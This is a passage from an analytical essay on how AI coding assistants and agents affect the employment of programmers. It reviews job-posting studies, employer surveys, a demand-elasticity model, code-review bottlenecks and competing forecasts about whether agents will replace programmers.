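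In both studies, adopters hired fewer juniors and didn't push more people out. The Copilot study is better evidence that AI was the cause, because firms didn't choose their review dates with Copilot in mind. Hosseini and Lichtinger's results are more precise and cover more of the economy, but are easier to explain by causes other than AI.

### Total job advertisements

A week after Crane and Soto's paper, the Federal Reserve Board published a short note with a different conclusion. In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, Liu and Webber (2026) found no sign that industries or firms that used more AI were advertising fewer jobs. They analyzed online job advertisements from September 2023 to November 2025 and measured AI use in two ways.

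The first measure came from a Census Bureau survey that asks businesses whether they use AI to produce goods or services. Liu and Webber compared 72 industries and looked for changes in job advertising one month to a year later. Seven of their eight estimates were positive, but only one was statistically significant.

This comparison could not have detected a fall in programmer hiring of the size that Raymond and Dillon found. Programmers are 3.7 percent of US workers. If another 10 percent of firms in a typical industry adopted AI and each cut its job advertisements for programmers by 29 percent, the industry's total job advertisements would fall by about 0.1 percent. For the same difference in AI use, the six-month estimate has a margin of error of more than 3 percent in either direction.

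The second measure is the share of a firm's job advertisements that ask for skills in AI or machine learning. It is much more precise, because it covers more than a million firms over time. Firms with a higher share posted slightly more jobs in the following months, but the difference had disappeared after a year. Even if AI was the cause, which Liu and Webber don't claim, it would have raised the number of job advertisements in 2025 by only 0.04 to 0.13 percent.

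That result is weak evidence about the effects of coding assistants. A bank that gives Copilot to all its developers doesn't count as an adopter unless it also advertises for people with AI skills. Firms that advertise for those skills are probably starting new projects, so the measure selects firms with a reason to hire.

Liu and Webber acknowledge that steady totals could hide losses in some occupations if firms advertised other jobs instead. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* found such changes. The AI exposure of the work described in US job advertisements fell during 2023 and had only partly recovered by mid-2025. From the third quarter of 2023 on, about 52 percent of the drop came from employers advertising a different mix of jobs, and 39 percent from changes in the tasks they listed for similar jobs. Liu and Webber's note is good evidence against a general fall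 in hiring because of AI, but it doesn't rule out a fall in hiring of junior programmers.

### What employers report

Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports the most recent evidence, from an August 2026 New York Fed survey of businesses in New York and northern New Jersey. In the survey, 61 percent of service firms used AI, up from 40 percent a year earlier, and 51 percent of manufacturers did, up from 26 percent. At the median service firm with AI, only 17 percent of workers used it.

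The survey asked firms with AI how they had adjusted their workforces because of it. The answers from service firms were:

| Adjustment because of AI | August 2025 (percent) | August 2026 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Laid off workers | 1 | 4 |
| Hired fewer workers than otherwise | 12 | 15 |
| Hired more workers | about 13 | 13 |
| Retrained workers | not given | just over 33 |

No manufacturers reported layoffs because of AI in either year. Such layoffs have become more common among service firms but remain rare, and reduced hiring is almost four times as common. The two studies of adopters show the same pattern. The survey is recent enough to include a year or more of coding agents.

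Managers can only guess how many people they would have hired without AI, and the survey doesn't separate programmers from other workers. It also counts firms rather than jobs, so the numbers of jobs may differ even though the shares of firms that hired fewer and more workers are nearly equal. If 15 firms each hired 20 fewer programmers and 13 firms each hired one AI specialist, the survey would show the same near balance despite a net loss of 287 jobs.

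## How faster coding can lower or raise the number of programmers

In the New York Fed's survey, almost as many service firms had hired more people because of AI as had hired fewer. Both reactions make economic sense. A tool that speeds up coding lets a company write the same program with fewer programmers, but it also makes software cheaper, which may raise demand so much that the company needs more programmers. Crane and Soto wrote that it isn't clear in advance which effect will be larger.

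### The demand-response formula

Suppose a new tool lets each programmer produce A times as much software, and competition forces software companies to pass the whole saving on to customers. The price then falls to 1/A of its old level. How much more people buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Sales grow to A^e times their old level, but each unit takes only 1/A as much work, so the number of programmers changes by the factor

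A^e × (1/A) = A^(e − 1)

Employment grows if e is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) treats demand as central to how AI affects employment in general. The table shows how the number of programmers changes for different values of A and e.

| Output per programmer | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as much | −11% | 0 | +12% |
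| 2 times as much | −29% | 0 | +41% |
| 10 times as much | −68% | 0 | +216% |

In the top row, the price falls by 20 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by only 12 percent, so companies need 11 percent fewer programmers. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by 40 percent and companies need 12 percent more.

The formula makes job growth look more likely than it is, because it assumes that programmers' pay is the whole cost of software. If pay makes up only half of the price, a 25 percent rise in output per programmer lowers the price by 10 percent instead of 20. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise by 17 percent and companies need 6 percent fewer programmers. Employment would grow only if the elasticity were above about 2.1. The result is the same if software companies keep half of the saving as profit, or if their AI suppliers take that half in fees. *When Digitalization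 Transforms Itself* (2026) describes how an organization can become dependent on particular AI models to produce its software, which would make it easier for suppliers to charge high fees.

A is also smaller than the gain in coding speed because programmers don't spend all their time coding. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, an essay for the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) cite research estimating that developers spend between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding. A developer who spends 40 percent of the week coding and learns to do it twice as fast produces 25 percent more overall, since 1 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 1.25. Even if coding took no time, output would rise by only two thirds.

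Cheaper software creates programming jobs only if companies still need programmers to make it. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) says that for this to happen, demand must respond strongly to price and technology must be a poor substitute for the worker. If an AI agent could do the whole job alone, people might buy far more software without any company hiring a programmer.

Demand probably responds more over several years than over one. A bank whose developers become faster can't immediately double its list of projects, because managers first have to think of new products and find customers for them. Crane and Soto therefore think programmer employment is more likely to grow in the long run than in the short run. Slow growth in the first three years after ChatGPT doesn't rule out this long-run growth.

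### Hiring freezes in anticipation

Employers can also react before programmers become any more productive. Suppose a company has 100 programmers, loses 10 a year and expects AI to reduce the number it needs to 89 a year from now. If it keeps replacing the people who leave, it will have spent money on recruiting and training 10 programmers and will then have to dismiss 11. If it stops hiring now, it will have 90 programmers and need to dismiss only one.

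Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives, in which 21 percent said they had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI and another 39 percent said they had made small or moderate ones. Only 2 percent said they had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use.

These answers may exaggerate AI's role. In another survey, 59 percent of US hiring managers said they emphasize AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it is better received than a lack of money. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers to tick a box if AI contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026, only one company had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. But companies that only stop hiring don't have to fill in the form.

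Executives' forecasts are milder than the cuts they report. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives, who on balance expected AI to cause small near-term job losses. Larger companies mainly expected to cut routine clerical jobs, and smaller ones mainly to add technical jobs. These expectations would be surprising if most employers were preparing to do without programmers.

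### Coding under other job titles

Crane and Soto suggest that some programming may also be moving to people in other occupations, and there are signs of this at one software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that managers there submitted about 86 percent more code changes after they began using AI, compared with 27 to 42 percent more for engineers of various ranks. Most of these managers had written little code before, so their increase may be small in absolute terms. Still, the Fed study doesn't count IT managers as programmers, so it would miss any programming that moved to them.

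Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that much professional software work will move to other occupations. They note that people hoped FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL would cause such a shift, but it never happened because the hard part was judgment, not learning the programming language. The comparison is only partly convincing, because users still had to learn those languages, whereas an AI agent accepts instructions in plain English.

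They also suggest that some of the missing programmers may have started businesses, and that the Fed study can't capture self-employment. The household survey does cover freelancers, but a developer who founds a company and calls herself its chief executive would no longer count as a developer.

### Code review as a bottleneck

Extra code does not help customers until someone has checked it and put it into service. Programmers usually save their work in small steps called commits, then submit a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it is added to the program. If AI speeds up the writing but not the review, unreviewed pull requests pile up.

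Chen and Stratton followed this process at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Their data come from Jellyfish, a company whose software helps managers analyze their engineers' work, and cover about 300 million work events, such as code changes, completed tasks and meetings. Some firms take much longer than others to test and approve new software, so the two economists compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. They assumed that the delays had little to do with how fast a firm was growing.

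Coding assistants raised the number of commits by 9 percent. The estimated increases of 12 percent in lines of code and 5 percent in pull requests were not statistically significant. Coding agents had clearer effects, raising lines of code by 30 percent, commits by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent.

Finished work increased much less than the amount of code. Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in the number of tasks or larger projects that firms marked as complete in their tracking systems. For agents, they could rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. The tasks hadn't become bigger, judging by a statistical model's predictions of how long each would take. The extra code seems to have been delayed in review. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of the changes.

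The study found no significant effect on employment either. Its results rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in total staff after firms adopted agents, but they don't rule out a fall of up to 13.8 percent in the number of engineers. If output per engineer rose by 12 percent and the elasticity of demand were 0.5, firms would need 5.5 percent fewer engineers, a change the study would probably have missed.

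### From 180 percent more commits to 30 percent more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a developer who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, before so many people used AI. They found larger gains in coding, but these gains similarly shrank on the way to finished software.

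The table shows the percentage increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. "Autocomplete" means coding assistants like the first version of GitHub Copilot. Developers watch a supervised agent as it works, while an autonomous agent works on a task unwatched and then submits a pull request. Releases are the versions that developers publish for others to use. The last row is the sum of the unrounded effects.

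| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228 | 36 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
| Supervised agents | 741 | 109 | 65 | 26 | 20 |
| Autonomous agents | 658 | 34 | 72 | 14 | not measured |
| All three | 1,628 | 179 | 148 | 53 | 30 |

Coding activity thus rose by as much as 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the first figure includes the work of autonomous agents and the second doesn't. Excluding their work, commits rose by 145 percent, still almost five times the increase in releases.

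The gains are also smaller among the most active developers, who are presumably more likely to program for a living and so to count in the employment figures. Supervised agents raised commits by 62 percent among the most active quarter of developers, compared with 217 percent among the least active quarter. Part of the increase may not be due to AI. Commits also rose by 23 percent when developers adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, perhaps because people try new tools when they start a busy project.

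To explain the pattern, the economists modeled software production as a chain of steps, from lines of code to releases, in which people have to add their own effort at every step. They fitted the model to the autocomplete results. If the output of one step grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the output of the next step grows by the factor

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

This factor never exceeds 1.59, however large A becomes, so even an unlimited supply of code would raise the output of the next step by at most 59 percent. After all five steps between lines of code and releases, the formula gives a gain in releases of only about 9 percent, roughly what autocomplete has already achieved. If the model is right, tools that only write code can add little more, but agents now help with some of the later steps too.

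Consumers haven't made much use of the additional software. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. The total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed about the same, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 percent. This weakens the case that demand will grow quickly. But many apps are free, so the figures hardly test how buyers respond to lower prices. The study also doesn't cover internal and business software, which far more programmers work on than consumer apps.

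### A company that doubled its pull requests

A company can get more out of faster coding if it changes how it reviews code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied told its engineers to use AI to double their pull requests within a year. The researchers examined records of 802 developers and found that the average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

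AI accounted for only part of this. By comparing developers with their coworkers in the same month, He and colleagues estimated that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14 and 18 percent, but these probably understate the effect, which grows as people use the tools more. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. In parts of the code from before 2022, the gain was only 12 percent and not statistically significant. Employers with a lot of old software, such as banks and government agencies, may therefore benefit less.

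The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated review rose from 19 to 84 percent. Developers didn't have to undo changes more often, but some problems take longer to appear. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) found that agents made code 27 percent more complex in projects with written instructions for the agents and 53 percent more complex in projects without them. Complex code takes longer to maintain, so programmers may later lose some of the time they save now.

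The company's pull requests tripled in total and doubled per developer, so about 50% more people must have been submitting code. Some of them may have been managers or other staff who had rarely coded before. The company was also expanding and had an unlimited budget for AI tools, but its example shows that output per programmer can rise sharply without reducing the number of people who write code.

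### What gains of this size can explain

Given these results, higher productivity is unlikely to explain the whole slowdown in the Fed study. If growth slows by 2.5 percentage points a year, after three years there are about 7 percent fewer programmers than there would otherwise have been. For most of that time, programmers had only chatbots and coding assistants. If those tools raised output per programmer by 5 percent and demand had an elasticity of 0.5, employers would have needed 2.4 percent fewer programmers, about a third of the shortfall. With a gain of 12 percent, the highest of Chen and Stratton's estimates for assistants, they would have needed 5.5 percent fewer. But the 12 percent estimate is for lines of code, and finished work increased less.

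The rest of the slowdown would have to come from firms anticipating later productivity gains or from causes other than AI, such as interest rates. Hiring at firms that adopted Copilot also seems to have fallen by more than the productivity gains would justify. The estimated 29 percent drop in hiring would shrink a firm's technical staff by 7 or 8 percent if it lasted a year. Some of these firms may have cut hiring because they expected later gains, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish this.

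### The case that demand will sustain the occupation

Bessen argued in his March 2026 report that demand for software has grown faster than developers' productivity for decades and still is. The United States had 2.5 million software developers in February, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. He measured productivity as the country's inflation-adjusted software output per developer, which grew 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew faster, at about 9.3 percent a year, so companies needed more developers even though each one produced more.

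If all of that growth in output was a response to falling prices, and prices fell as fast as productivity rose, the elasticity of demand is about 1.5. But people also buy more software for other reasons, such as economic growth. If output would have grown by 4 percent a year anyway, only 5.3 points of the growth were a response to price. In that case, the elasticity is about 0.9, and the productivity gains slightly reduced the number of jobs. Bessen's figures show that demand has been growing quickly, but not how much of the growth came from cheaper software.

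The timing also fits his argument poorly. If demand is elastic, faster productivity growth should make employment grow faster, yet programmer employment grew more slowly after 2022. Higher interest rates may have held back demand then.

Bessen's figures are consistent with the Fed study only if other programming occupations lost jobs. The study's whole group of programmers grew 1 percent a year, which amounts to fewer than 200,000 jobs in this period. If software developers gained 400,000, the other occupations in the group must have lost more than 200,000, though some of those workers may only have changed job titles.

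Bessen thinks demand for software could stop being elastic, as demand for cloth did. In the early 19th century, the average adult had one set of clothes, according to VoxEU's *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment*. As machines made cloth cheaper, people bought so much more of it that textile employment grew for over a century. By the mid-20th century most closets were full, further price cuts added few sales, and jobs disappeared. Bessen thinks software jobs could disappear too if people ran out of uses for new programs, or if companies could produce software without any human labor, but he expects neither in the near future.

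Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further and argue that better AI alone won't replace software engineers. They divide the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering a product that someone has checked and takes responsibility for. AI has taken over much of the building, but people still have to understand users' needs and the business to decide what to build, and customers and courts want someone to hold responsible when software fails. Once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every competitor can use it, so companies have to compete on harder decisions that still need people.

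They also expect demand for software to keep growing. Farm employment collapsed when machines made farming more productive, because people can eat only so much. But the amount of software in the world has grown about a millionfold, and a modern car runs on about 100 million lines of code.

Their point about responsibility is a good reason to expect companies to keep some engineers, but we can't infer from it how many. One person can be responsible for the work of many AI agents, just as one crane operator (their own comparison) does the lifting of a large crew. They also rely on the fact that today's AI is too unreliable to ship important code without human checks, but that limit may not last.

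### The case that agents will replace programmers

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned of "an oncoming white collar bloodbath". His company sells coding agents and benefits if customers think they are powerful, but the case for job losses doesn't depend on his word. In its strongest form, the argument is that AI will next take over deciding, reviewing and testing. *Agentic Software* (2026) lists the engineer's continued role in design, testing and deployment among the structural weaknesses of today's AI-assisted development. On this view, the bottleneck that Chen and Stratton found gives companies a reason to remove people from the process.

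The bottleneck has already begun to move. Autocomplete only wrote code, but autonomous agents raised pull requests by 72 percent, twice as much as they raised commits, because they produce complete pull requests themselves. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and finished software to narrow as AI takes on later steps, and in their model output has no ceiling if AI can do every step without review. They also found that Claude Code's effect on commits jumped after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. The data in these studies end in the first half of 2026, so they don't cover agents released later that year.

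Evidence from October 2026 suggests that some developers are giving up human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyzed public code from 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. Someone other than the author still reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, that share fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. These developers skipped half of their reviews even before they had agents, so they are hardly typical. But together with the company that automated its reviews, they show that human review is partly a choice, and that employers can stop paying for it if they trust the agents enough.

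If that happens, elastic demand will protect programmers much less. Suppose agents let one programmer do the work of ten. Customers would have to buy ten times as much software to keep today's programmers employed. If the elasticity stays at 1.5, the formula predicts even more jobs in this case. But nobody has measured how buyers respond to price cuts of 90 percent, and the history of textiles suggests that the response weakens as people's needs are met. Demand more than kept up when software output per developer rose 2.5-fold, but that increase was spread over 22 years, from 2003 to 2025.

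In the first half of 2026, advertisements for software developers rose while those for other jobs fell, so employers weren't acting as if they would need only a tenth of their programmers within a year or two. The advertisements don't show what will happen if agents become reliable enough to work without review, because most employers haven't yet had to decide how many programmers they would keep.
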